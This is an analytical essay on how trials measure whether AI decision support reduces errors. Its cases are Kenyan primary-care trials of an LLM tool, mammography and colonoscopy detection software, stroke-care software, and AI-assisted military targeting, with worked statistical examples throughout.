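A clinic can phone its patients a week later to ask how they are, whatever treatment the clinician chose, so selective labels cause less trouble in medical studies than in bail studies. But most people who come in with a cough or a fever recover under almost any treatment, so the calls find few failures, and only a very large trial can detect a change in the failure rate. Researchers therefore often ask experts to judge the decisions from the clinicians' notes instead. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes the choice as a balance between measures that researchers can clearly trace to the AI and measures that matter more to patients, such as deaths, which many other things also affect.

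Two studies in 2025 applied both kinds of measure to AI Consult, the tool with green, yellow and red alerts that Penda Health uses in its Kenyan clinics.

### Two studies of AI Consult

Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians in each clinic. OpenAI, which funded the study, chose 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to read the notes of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table covers the main period, which began on 1 March. Its error rates are calculated from the published relative reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

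| | Errors without AI | Errors with AI | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

All four reductions were statistically significant. Even with the tool, though, the raters found an error in about half of the treatment plans.

The second study began four days after the first ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomized 103 clinical officers, mid-level practitioners with a three-year diploma, and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. Their main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants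 who did not know which officers had the tool phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two family physicians independently judged every reported event.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure with AI were 0.77 times the odds without it (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, so the difference could be due to chance. Six Kenyan family physicians also rated the notes of 2,000 visits. Officers with AI had higher odds of a better rating for their diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74), treatment plan (1.71) and completeness (1.68), and each of these differences is very unlikely to be due to chance.

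The two studies' results are more similar than their headlines. In both, physicians who read the notes preferred the work of clinicians with AI, and patient outcomes did not differ significantly. In the first study, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had AI and 4.3% of the other patients said by phone that they felt no better, but about 60% of patients did not answer the call.

The studies also differed in how much they encouraged clinicians to use the tool. In March, Penda's managers began coaching the clinicians who had it and showing them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. In February, before the coaching, diagnostic errors had fallen by only 6% and treatment errors by 4%, which could be chance. The first study's headline figures therefore reflect the tool plus a campaign to make people use it. In the trial, nobody gave officers extra incentives to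 use the tool, so Agweyu and colleagues measured it in ordinary use.

### Better notes or better decisions?

AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more. By the end of the first study, the median note had 600 characters with the tool and 490 without. A rater who has only the note may mark a correct diagnosis as an error because the note does not support it. One of the faults listed on the rating form was a diagnosis too specific for the documentation.

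Longer notes alone could produce the whole measured gain in diagnosis. Suppose clinicians get 250 of every 1,000 diagnoses wrong, with or without AI, and the raters catch all of these. Suppose the raters also mark correct diagnoses as wrong when the notes give too little detail, 95 times without AI and 40 times with it. The raters would then record 345 errors without AI and 290 with it, a fall of 16%, although no patient got a better diagnosis.

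This is the extreme case, and some of the evidence counts against it. The raters also reported fewer wrong medications in the AI group, and those errors are harder to attribute to incomplete notes. Clinicians with the tool spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit, compared with 13.0 for those without it, and the extra time could have improved the care as well as the record. But history-taking errors fell the most, and with those it is hardest to tell whether a clinician didn't ask a question or didn't record the answer.

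The trial also measured some practices directly. Officers prescribed antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients with AI and 79% without, and newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of eligible adults with AI and 5.5% without. Neither difference was significant. These counts do not show the improvement that the raters saw, although some of the groups were small. Only 315 patients had a fever and complete antibiotic data.

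Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, directly tested the worry about notes at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers, who have less training than physicians, examined a patient and wrote a care plan, then revised it after a language model commented on it. A physician then examined the same patient, gave the actual treatment, and later graded both plans without being told which was which. The study recorded the decisions of a human alone and of a human with AI on the same case, which hardly any other study does. The setup was somewhat less realistic than ordinary care because the health workers knew that nobody would act on their plans.

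The health workers changed the diagnosis in 41% of cases and the prescriptions in 54%. After 95% of visits, they said the AI had helped them give better care. The physicians who had seen the patients found little improvement. For 59 patients, academic physicians also graded the plans from the written records.

| Who graded the plans | Plans with any error, without AI | Change with AI |
|---|---|---|
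| On-site physicians, 450 patients | 64% | −0.9 points |
| On-site physicians, the 59 patients | 93% | −3.6 points |
| Academic physicians, the same 59 patients | 63% | −15.8 points |

Only the last change was statistically significant. The academic physicians, who had more training, may have been right. The gap came largely from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom they valued the AI's extra treatment more than the on-site physicians did. The on-site physicians may have underrated a long-term risk, or they may have known from talking to the patients that the treatment would not help. Abaluck and colleagues picked the 59 patients for their unusual ratings, so these patients do not represent the rest.

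Research staff offered patients with relevant symptoms laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia, because the results do not depend on anyone's notes or opinions. After reading the AI's advice, health workers dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative. One health worker also mistakenly dropped a test that would have been positive, although the AI had advised confirming a positive result before starting treatment. Health workers added 27 anaemia tests and 15 urine tests, and one test in each group was positive. The AI did not significantly improve the detection of any of the three conditions or the match between patients and treatments.

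The laboratory results cover three conditions, so they cannot rule out gains in others. But they give a reason to discount ratings by people who work from records, and both Penda studies use such ratings as their evidence of better decisions. Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI language models rate the notes. Treatment errors fell by 19% and 22% in the models' ratings, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. AI Consult runs on an OpenAI model, so clinicians may have learned to write notes that such models rate highly.

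Patient reports have their own bias. In the first study, patients whose medication raters judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards than patients whose medication they judged appropriate (7.9% against 12.3%). A tool that stopped needless antibiotics could therefore score worse on this measure.

### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

The trial's unadjusted odds ratio for treatment failure is (102 / 4,591) ÷ (94 / 4,560), or 1.08, which slightly favours care without AI. The adjusted odds ratio is 0.77, which favours AI. Press accounts differed in which result they reported. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the raw failure rates, 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a "23% decrease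 in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant, although treatment had failed in more patients with AI than without.

The most likely cause is that the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, because Agweyu and colleagues randomized officers rather than patients. The Zimmerman clinic treated 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the other group, while the Pipeline clinic treated 2% and 13%. If failures are more common at some clinics, the group with more patients there looks worse.

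| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 60 of 1,500 (4.0%) | 80 of 2,500 (3.2%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 25 of 2,500 (1.0%) | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 85 of 4,000 (2.1%) | 92 of 4,000 (2.3%) |

AI lowers the failure rate by a fifth in each clinic, but the combined rate is higher with AI because most of the AI group went to the clinic with sicker patients. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

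The trial's statistical model includes a separate starting level of risk for each clinic and each officer, then estimates how much AI changes the odds from there. If one busy officer in the AI group had 15 failures, a comparison of raw counts would attribute all of them to the AI, while the model would attribute many of them to that officer.

The adjusted figure is the better estimate because it allows for chance imbalances, but it depends on a model fitted to only 196 failures, about 12 per clinic. Adding the patients' age, sex and diagnosis and the officers' experience moved the estimate to 0.72, with an interval from 0.50 to 1.03. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI, but the method pulls those for clinics with few failures towards the overall average, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that AI prevented about five failures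 per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 prevented to one caused.

### Visits that broke the protocol

The main analysis includes 9,347 of the 10,591 eligible patients who consented. Busy clinics account for most of the gap. The researchers excluded 570 visits in which the officer had not agreed to take part, 306 patients who saw officers from both groups, and another 254 who saw several officers from the same group.

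Leaving patients out after randomization can bias a result in either direction. Patients who see several officers may have more complicated problems, and a useful tool might help them most or might send more of them to a second officer. There is little sign of a large distortion, since the 254 excluded patients were split almost evenly between the groups. The researchers also lost touch with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other. If a tenth of those patients had failed treatment, there would be about six more failures in the AI group and three more in the other, a small change compared with the width of the interval.

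Agweyu and colleagues report almost identical results from an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps patients in their randomized groups, and a per-protocol analysis, which drops visits that didn't follow the trial protocol. This is less reassuring than usual because the researchers had already removed most of the irregular visits from both analyses, which differ by 33 patients.

Another kind of deviation, in which the control group is exposed to AI, nearly always shrinks the measured effect. If a share *c* of control visits had AI, the measured difference between the groups is about (1 − *c*) times the true one. A configuration error briefly gave some control officers access to the tool, but it affected only 45 visits, about 1% of the control group's, too few to matter much. Control officers learning from colleagues who had AI could matter more, because officers from both groups worked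 in the same clinics. In the first study, a clinician said that better notes had had "a ripple effect on non users of AI".

The first study may have made AI Consult's effect look smaller in the second. When the trial began, about half of Penda's officers had just used the tool for up to eleven weeks. Unless the trial kept the same groups, much of its control group had probably already learned from the tool, and the group's failure rate would be lower than that of officers who had never used it.

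### A thousand red alerts

The expert panel reviewed the advice in 1,000 cases where the tool had shown an officer a red alert, its most serious warning. The panel judged the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases, mostly safe and appropriate in 424, somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 31, and clearly unsafe and inappropriate in 11. It was neutral on the other 40.

The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officer's response was justified in only 284 cases. Even if the other 716 included all 427 cases in which officers followed the advice fully or not at all, the panel must have found at least 289 of the 573 partial responses unjustified.

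Red alerts can be used to measure how often the tool gives a bad warning, but not how often it fails to warn. In the first study, the physicians who rated the notes found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red alert about treatment, 54% of those that ended with yellow, and 34% of those that ended with green. Treatment errors were therefore more common when the alert was more severe, but the raters still found errors in about a third of the treatment plans that the tool cleared. The colours did not track errors in the choice of tests, which the raters found in 29% of red, 33% of yellow and 31% of green visits.

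Both studies used GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. A current model would probably catch more errors, but it would not by itself change how officers respond to alerts. In Nigeria, health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

### How many patients a rare error takes

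Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. To detect a fall from a rate *p*₁ to a rate *p*₂, the number of patients in each group must be about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false finding at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The terms in square brackets measure how much the counts vary by chance. The difference between the rates appears squared in the denominator, so a trial that looks for half the difference needs roughly four times as many patients. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.8%:

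7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0177) / 0.002² ≈ 73,000 patients in each group

The formula assumes that patients are independent of each other, but the same officer's habits affect all of that officer's patients. Researchers therefore multiply *n* by a design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of patients per officer and *ρ* measures how similar their outcomes are. The trial's planners assumed a design effect of 1.5. With 90 patients per officer, that corresponds to a *ρ* of less than 0.006, so even a slight similarity in outcomes means a trial needs 50% more patients.

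| Fall to detect | Patients per group, if independent | With a design effect of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure, 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 3,500 |
| Treatment failure, 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 16,000 |
| Treatment failure, 2.0% to 1.8% | 73,000 | 110,000 |
| Death or hospital stay, 0.4% to 0.3% | 55,000 | 82,000 |
| Death, 0.06% to 0.03% | 78,000 | 118,000 |

The trial had about 4,700 patients in each group, enough to detect the difference in the first row of the table but far too few for the rest. The adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 corresponds to a fall from 2.0% to a little over 1.5%, and if that is the true effect, the trial had only about a 30% chance of detecting it. The last two rows use baseline rates close to those in the trial, in which six people died and 27 went to hospital. Bilal Mateen, a senior researcher on the trial, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take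 about 139,000 people. The researchers considered extending the trial but decided against it because of cost and logistics.

So "no significant difference" is a weak finding here, and equally weak evidence of safety. Agweyu and colleagues warn that their trial could provide little evidence about rare harms. With so few deaths, researchers can review cases one by one instead. Korom and colleagues examined 12 safety reports from the first study and found none in which the tool's advice had caused harm. In six, three from each group, the tool had produced a warning that might have prevented or reduced the harm if the clinician had seen it and acted on it. One of the six involved an infant with low oxygen who died early in the rollout, when the software did not reliably display red alerts. Such reviews cover only harm that somebody noticed and reported, and reviewers can recognise an unheeded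 warning more easily than a bad suggestion that looked reasonable.

A longer follow-up might show benefits that a 14-day follow-up cannot. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told NPR she would have sent home a baby with a fever and a stuffy nose if the tool had not prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent him home, his cold would probably have cleared up within two weeks, and the trial would have recorded a successful treatment.

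A less hopeful explanation comes from Alastair Denniston, another of the trial's researchers, who points out that many conditions in primary care get better by themselves, so even much better reasoning may change few outcomes. In that case a larger trial would show only a tiny benefit. The tool costs about four cents per patient, and antibiotic costs were 15 cents per patient lower in the AI group, so even a tiny benefit might be worth having.

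### Interval cancers as a check on missed cases

Screening offers a better way to count misses, because a cancer that screening overlooks often becomes apparent within a couple of years. Gommers and colleagues used this method in MASAI, a Swedish mammography trial in which the software determined how many radiologists would read each scan and marked suspicious areas for them. The trial had 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the standard double-reading group, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

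Women find most interval cancers, the ones that appear between screenings, through symptoms, however the scan was read, so counting them does not favour either way of reading. Randomization should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers to find, so the group whose scans were read without AI provides the human baseline.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
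| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, and false alarms did not increase. This is much stronger evidence than a reader study provides, because the radiologists were doing their normal work on real patients, and the researchers followed up to see which patients had been missed.

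The sensitivity figure needs some care, however, because it rises when screening finds more cancers, even if no fewer appear in the interval before the next screening. The rates imply about 338 cancers found at screening with AI and 262 without, and about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. AI therefore helped to find about 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared in the interval, and that difference could be chance. Even if AI had prevented no interval cancers, finding 76 more at screening would have raised sensitivity from 73.8% to 78.4%. Most of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening or, in some cases, never. Earlier detection may still have helped some of these women, but only later rounds of screening and longer follow-up can show how many.

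The trial mainly tested whether AI support was no worse than standard reading, within a non-inferiority margin of 20% that the researchers set beforehand. AI support would pass if the data ruled out a rate of interval cancers more than 20% above that of standard reading. The rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate with standard reading, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so AI support narrowly passed. The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. A true increase of 15% would fit the data, though not as well as a decrease.

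A 20% margin allows about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women. Whether that is acceptable depends on the benefits to clinics. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that AI cut the number of readings by 44% in the trial's earlier results. Screening with AI also found more cancers. Despite that article's headline, interval cancers were less common with AI.

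Protocol deviations are more dangerous in a non-inferiority trial because mixing up the groups makes them look more alike. This hides a benefit in a trial like Penda's, but it helps a tool pass a non-inferiority test. Researchers also need to set the margin in advance. The upper limit of the adjusted interval in the Kenyan trial was 1.08, which would meet a 20% margin, but Agweyu and colleagues had not set one and rightly do not treat their result as proof of equal safety.

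### A trial in which patients did better

Zhang, Ding and Jing (2026), in *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality*, found a clear difference in patient outcomes. Their trial, GOLDEN BRIDGE II, randomized 77 hospitals in China and enrolled 21,603 people with a recent ischaemic stroke, which is caused by a blocked artery. In 38 hospitals, software analysed brain scans, classified the cause of the stroke and recommended treatments. The other 39 gave their usual care.

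Within three months, 2.9% of patients in the hospitals with the software had a new vascular event, meaning another stroke, a heart attack or a death from vascular disease, compared with 3.9% in the others. After adjustment, the rate was 26% lower (confidence interval 7% to 42%). At 12 months, the figures were 4.0% and 5.5%. Rates of bleeding, the main danger of drugs that prevent clots, did not differ significantly between the two groups.

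The trial succeeded partly because it was large and its patients had just had a stroke, which put them at high risk of another. It recorded 736 events in three months, nearly four times as many as the 196 treatment failures in Kenya. By the formula above, detecting a fall from 3.9% to 2.9% takes about 5,100 independent patients per group. The trial had more than twice that many, enough to allow for similarities between patients in the same hospital. Doctors have drugs that reduce the risk of another stroke, so reminding them to prescribe the right one can make a difference within weeks.

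The size of the benefit is still hard to explain. Hospitals with the software delivered 91.4% of the recommended steps in stroke care, compared with 89.8% at the others. Each patient was eligible for about 7.6 steps, so the software added roughly 12 steps and prevented about one vascular event per 100 patients. If the added steps were the whole cause, one in every 12 would have prevented a stroke, a heart attack or a death within three months, which is a remarkably high rate. The software may have improved care in ways the checklist didn't measure, for example by identifying the cause of the stroke correctly, which would lead to a better choice of drug. The hospitals may also have differed in other ways. BMJ Group's *Offers a more efficient and scalable method for improving stroke care* reports the researchers' caution that care patterns and later outpatient treatment might have affected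 the findings.

Disability and deaths from all causes did not differ significantly, which one physician who reviewed the trial called slightly anomalous. As in Kenya, there may have been too few deaths to show a modest change. Small numbers are a less likely explanation for disability, which is common after a stroke, but much of that disability comes from the first stroke, which happened before the software gave its advice.

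Hospitals in the software group also trained their physicians to use the system, so the trial tested a package, as the first Penda study did. No group received only the software or only the training. Another reviewer expected the largest gains in hospitals that follow guidelines poorly or unevenly and doubted that the result would carry over to other settings.

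## When AI support increases the number of decisions

In the bail and clinic trials, AI support hardly changed the number of decisions, because every defendant had a hearing and every patient had a visit with or without it. Software that searches for polyps or military targets gives people more cases to decide, so its effect on errors depends on two numbers:

total errors = number of decisions × error rate

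Halving the error rate reduces total errors only if the number of decisions less than doubles. Suppose a targeting cell makes 100 decisions a year and gets 10% wrong, which is 10 errors. With software, it makes 5,000 decisions a year and gets 5% wrong, which is 250 errors. To make no more than 10 errors, it would need an error rate of 0.2% or less, a fiftieth of its original rate.

### Cases that people used to pass over

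This calculation assumes that the cell is as accurate on the 4,900 added cases as on the original 100. That is unlikely, because a cell that can handle only 100 targets a year usually picks those with the strongest evidence, and the software adds targets that nobody had noticed or thought worth pursuing. The table shows results for different error rates on the added cases, assuming that the software halves the rate on the original 100, from 10% to 5%.

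| Error rate on the 4,900 added cases | Total errors | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.2% |
| 5% | 250 | 5.0% |
| 10% | 495 | 9.9% |
| 20% | 985 | 19.7% |

In the last row, the cell's overall error rate has almost doubled, although the software halved the errors on the 100 cases the cell would have handled anyway. A study of only those 100 cases would show that AI support reduces errors, while a before-and-after comparison of the cell's overall error rate would show that it increases them.

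The added cases can also be easier than the old ones, which makes a tool look better than it is. Suppose a force carries out 100 strikes and 10 of them harm civilians. It then adds 900 strikes on remote warehouses, and 9 of those harm civilians. The share of strikes that harm civilians falls from 10% to 1.9%, even though the original strikes are no safer and the number of harmful strikes has risen from 10 to 19.

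### What to divide by

Backers of AI support reasonably answer this arithmetic by saying that not making a decision can also be an error. A clinic that never examines someone with high blood pressure makes no wrong diagnosis, but the person still goes untreated.

In a hypothetical district of 10,000 people, 500 have high blood pressure. Without AI, the clinic has time to examine 1,000 people, including 100 with high blood pressure. With AI, it examines 5,000, including 350 with high blood pressure.

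| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses | 100 | 250 |
| Ill people never examined | 400 | 150 |
| Errors per 100 diagnoses | 10 | 5 |
| Errors made in the clinic per year | 100 | 250 |
| Errors per 100 residents, counting ill people never examined | 5 | 4 |

The software halves the clinic's error rate, but the clinic now makes two and a half times as many errors. The last row is the most useful for the district as a whole, and by that measure the software helps. It helps only because the 4,000 added patients include 250 who are ill. If they included only 50, the clinic would leave 350 ill people unexamined, and the district's total would be 600 errors with the software, compared with 500 without it.

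Errors per person can rise even as errors per examination fall, if the software leads to more examinations of the same people. Someone examined once a year with a 10% error rate has a 10% chance of a wrong diagnosis that year. With five examinations at a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one wrong diagnosis rises to 23%, if the errors are independent.

The reply is harder to apply to war. International humanitarian law permits armed forces to attack lawful targets but does not oblige them to, so sparing one is not a legal error. It may still be a serious mistake if the target is a missile launcher about to fire on a city. Whether attacking more targets reduces errors therefore depends on how many of the spared targets would have killed someone, which nobody records.

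### Polyp detection in colonoscopy

The best evidence on the decisions AI adds comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes polyps, small growths that occasionally turn into cancer. Detection software draws a box around anything on the live video that looks like a polyp, and the doctor decides whether to remove it. Most bowel cancers develop from one type of polyp, the adenoma, so trials usually measure the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one.

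Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues, in *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, report the pooled results of 44 randomized trials with more than 30,000 patients.

| | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one adenoma | 36.7% | 44.7% |
| Patients with an advanced, higher-risk growth | 11.5% | 12.7% |
| Patients with a harmless type of polyp | 28.8% | 34.0% |
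| Average inspection time | 9.7 minutes | 10.3 minutes |

For every 100 colonoscopy patients, doctors using the software found adenomas in eight more, an advanced growth in about one more, and harmless polyps in about five more. Six studies measured misses by giving each patient a second colonoscopy. Doctors missed 35% of adenomas without the software and 16% with it. By the usual definition of a false negative, the software cut errors by about half.

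The gain varies between tools and hospitals. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* pooled 48 trials and estimated that three widely tested products raised the share of patients found to have an adenoma by 15%, 18% and 26%. But in *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, a trial with 497 patients at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada, the share was 38.4% with the software and 37.7% without, which is no real difference.

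Finding extra adenomas helps patients only if some would have become cancer. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 1,356 patients at four Taiwanese hospitals whose doctors already found many adenomas. Doctors found 1.41 adenomas per patient with the software and 1.20 without it, a statistically significant increase. The share of patients with at least one detected adenoma rose from 53.3% to 58.5%, which narrowly missed statistical significance. About three-quarters of the increase in adenomas per patient came from adenomas of 5 millimetres or less, and the number of advanced adenomas did not differ significantly.

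Finding these small polyps leads to further decisions. Under American guidelines, 10.4% of patients in the software group should return for another colonoscopy in three to five years, compared with 7.2% of the others. The pooled trials showed a significant rise in needless removals, but Hsu and colleagues found none, perhaps because experienced doctors at these hospitals recognised harmless polyps and left them alone.

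### From polyps to cancers

In *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy*, Downes, Dadswell and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 studies and found no data on whether patients later developed or died of cancer. The only estimates come from a computer simulation of 100,000 people in their sixties over ten years. Bretthauer and colleagues give its results for 10,000 people.

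| Over ten years, per 10,000 people | Without software | With software | Range for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancers | 82 | 71 | 35 fewer to 17 more |
| Deaths from bowel cancer | 15 | 13 | 10 fewer to 18 more |
| People who need follow-up colonoscopies | 2,645 | 3,280 | 582 more to 688 more |
| Cases of bleeding | 19 | 20 | 9 fewer to 11 more |

The estimates in the table can be presented favourably, as a 13% cut in bowel cancer, or sceptically, as one patient in 900 avoiding cancer while one in 16 has to come back for more examinations. They imply about 58 extra people in follow-up for each cancer prevented, and the range shows that the extra follow-up is far more certain than the benefit.

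In the same simulation, the gain is even smaller for people who have a colonoscopy because of a positive stool test. With AI, their ten-year risk of cancer falls from 5.82% to 5.77%, according to HospiMedica's *AI assisted colonoscopy detects more polyps but has modest effect on cancer risk*.

Patients of doctors who find more adenomas develop fewer cancers afterwards, and the simulation behind these small benefits assumes that the same holds when software finds the adenomas. Clinical experts advising Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) doubted this, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (NICE, 2026). The data on doctors date from before AI, when those who found more adenomas probably did so through better technique, which exposes more of the bowel wall. Software can mark only what the camera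 shows. One expert added that fewer than 0.1% of polyps under 5 millimetres become cancer. If the experts are right, the simulation overstates the benefit, but patients still have the extra follow-up.

### One body of evidence, different recommendations

In 2025 three expert panels considered whether doctors should routinely use the software, and reached different conclusions from largely the same evidence. *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025), a guideline in *The BMJ*, advised against it. The American Gastroenterological Association's *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy* made no recommendation, although the association had worked with the BMJ team on the evidence review (The Hospitalist, 2025). The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, whose panel Bretthauer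 led, recommended the software by 13 votes to 6. Both the BMJ and European panels called their recommendations weak.

The European majority cared more about possibly avoiding a cancer, while the BMJ panel cared more about sparing many patients extra colonoscopies and worry. The European panel also limited its advice to screening and the monitoring of people who have had polyps, while the BMJ guideline covers patients with symptoms as well. A larger trial of polyp detection would not settle the disagreement over values, but a trial that followed patients for cancer might, if the benefit were large enough or close enough to zero for both panels to agree on how much it matters.

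Some of the added volume comes from follow-up rules, which call patients back according to the number and size of their polyps. Panels wrote those rules for doctors working without the software. The AGA suggests reassessing the follow-up intervals as detection rises. If tiny adenomas no longer triggered an earlier return, the software could keep much of whatever benefit it has, with less burden on patients.

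In March 2026, NICE instead allowed English hospitals to use six of the tools for four years, on condition that their makers collect data on cancers that appear after a colonoscopy and on changes in follow-up. This limits the risk of the software becoming standard before anyone knows whether it helps.

### The older mammography software

An earlier generation of software gave American radiologists more decisions to make on each mammogram by marking suspicious areas, which they had to accept or dismiss. It did not bring in more women for screening. The FDA approved the software in 1998, the public insurer Medicare was paying for it by 2002, and radiologists used it on 74% of mammograms by 2008, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

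Fenton, Taplin, Carney and colleagues (2007) studied 43 American clinics, seven of which began using computer-aided detection software between 1998 and 2002. Radiologists at those seven found about as many cancers after the change (4.20 per 1,000 mammograms) as before (4.15). The share of healthy women they correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by 19.7%, according to Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy*. The drop in correctly cleared women means about 30 more false alarms per 1,000 mammograms.

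Fenton and colleagues did not randomize the seven clinics, so other things that happened there in those years could explain part of the change. Constance Lehman and colleagues published a larger study in 2015, covering 323,973 women screened between 2003 and 2009. *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* reports that radiologists in Lehman's study found 85.3% of cancers and correctly cleared 91.6% of healthy women with the software, compared with 87.3% and 91.4% without it. The extra false alarms did not recur, but the software still did not help radiologists find cancers.

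Modern software performs better, and in the MASAI trial it helped radiologists find more cancers without more false alarms. The older software is still a warning that clinics can adopt a tool well before the evidence arrives, since American clinics had been buying it for nearly a decade by the time Fenton and colleagues published.

### More targets

To illustrate the change of scale in war, Shereshevsky compares a human process that might identify 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that could generate 50 in a day. At that rate, the system would generate 18,250 targets in a year. If 10 of the original 100 were wrong, the system would need an error rate of about 0.05% to keep the number of wrong targets at 10 a year.

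Reports from Israel also suggest that AI support can increase the number of targeting decisions. In earlier wars, Israel's air force ran out of known targets within a few weeks. In 2019 the government set up a directorate of hundreds of soldiers and analysts to build a bank of targets before the next war, according to a commentary by Noah Sylvia for RUSI, a British defence research institute. The Israeli military and the press have credited an AI system called Habsora, or Gospel, with speeding up this work. Sylvia doubts that it produces finished targets by itself, but accepts that software of this kind would make the directorate faster.

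The American figures are larger. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that 20 people in a US Army corps used the Maven Smart System, the successor to the Project Maven software, to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. In the war that began in February 2026, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to White House figures cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Klare also describes how Maven helped to choose the targets. After a strike, the system can review the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. Across 13,000 targets, each percentage point of error would mean 130 wrong targets.

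These figures don't measure how many attacks the software caused. A military that needs 20 people where it once needed 2,000 could have the others check each target more thoroughly, have them find more targets, or send them home. The count for Iran includes targets that American planners would have found without AI, such as large, well-known bases.

### Did limited capacity restrain attacks?

Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that slow target-finding used to protect people. The law of war limits violence, and armies usually stayed well below that limit, partly for moral and practical reasons and partly because they could not find and attack every target the law allowed. Software removes much of that last constraint. Shereshevsky presents this as theory rather than a finding.

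This objection would apply even if the software never made a mistake. The law allows attacks that kill civilians, as long as the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military gain. If lawful attacks kill an average of one civilian each, 100 attacks kill 100 civilians and 5,000 attacks kill 5,000. An evaluation that counts only unlawful or mistaken attacks would find no errors in either case.

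This gets worse because an army that attacks more targets will reach less important ones. In a press investigation carried by NZ Herald, some people familiar with Israeli practice argue that automation made it easy to generate many targets, including low-level militants, and so enabled the military to accept more civilian deaths than in the past. Shereshevsky and Shany consider allowing strikes assisted by such software only against high-value targets, or presuming a strike unlawful if it would cause more than a fixed amount of civilian harm. Shereshevsky acknowledges that "high-value" is hard to define and that defenders might respond by hiding more of their forces among civilians.

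Shereshevsky leaves open whether destruction in a bitter urban war would have been much lower without the software. That depends on what was limiting the number of attacks. In the hypothetical table, a force can find 50 targets a day without software and 300 with it.

| What limits the force | Attacks commanders want per day | Attacks its aircraft can carry out | Attacks without software | Attacks with software |
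|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | 200 | 150 | 50 | 150 |
| Commanders' restraint | 40 | 150 | 40 | 40 |
| Aircraft | 200 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

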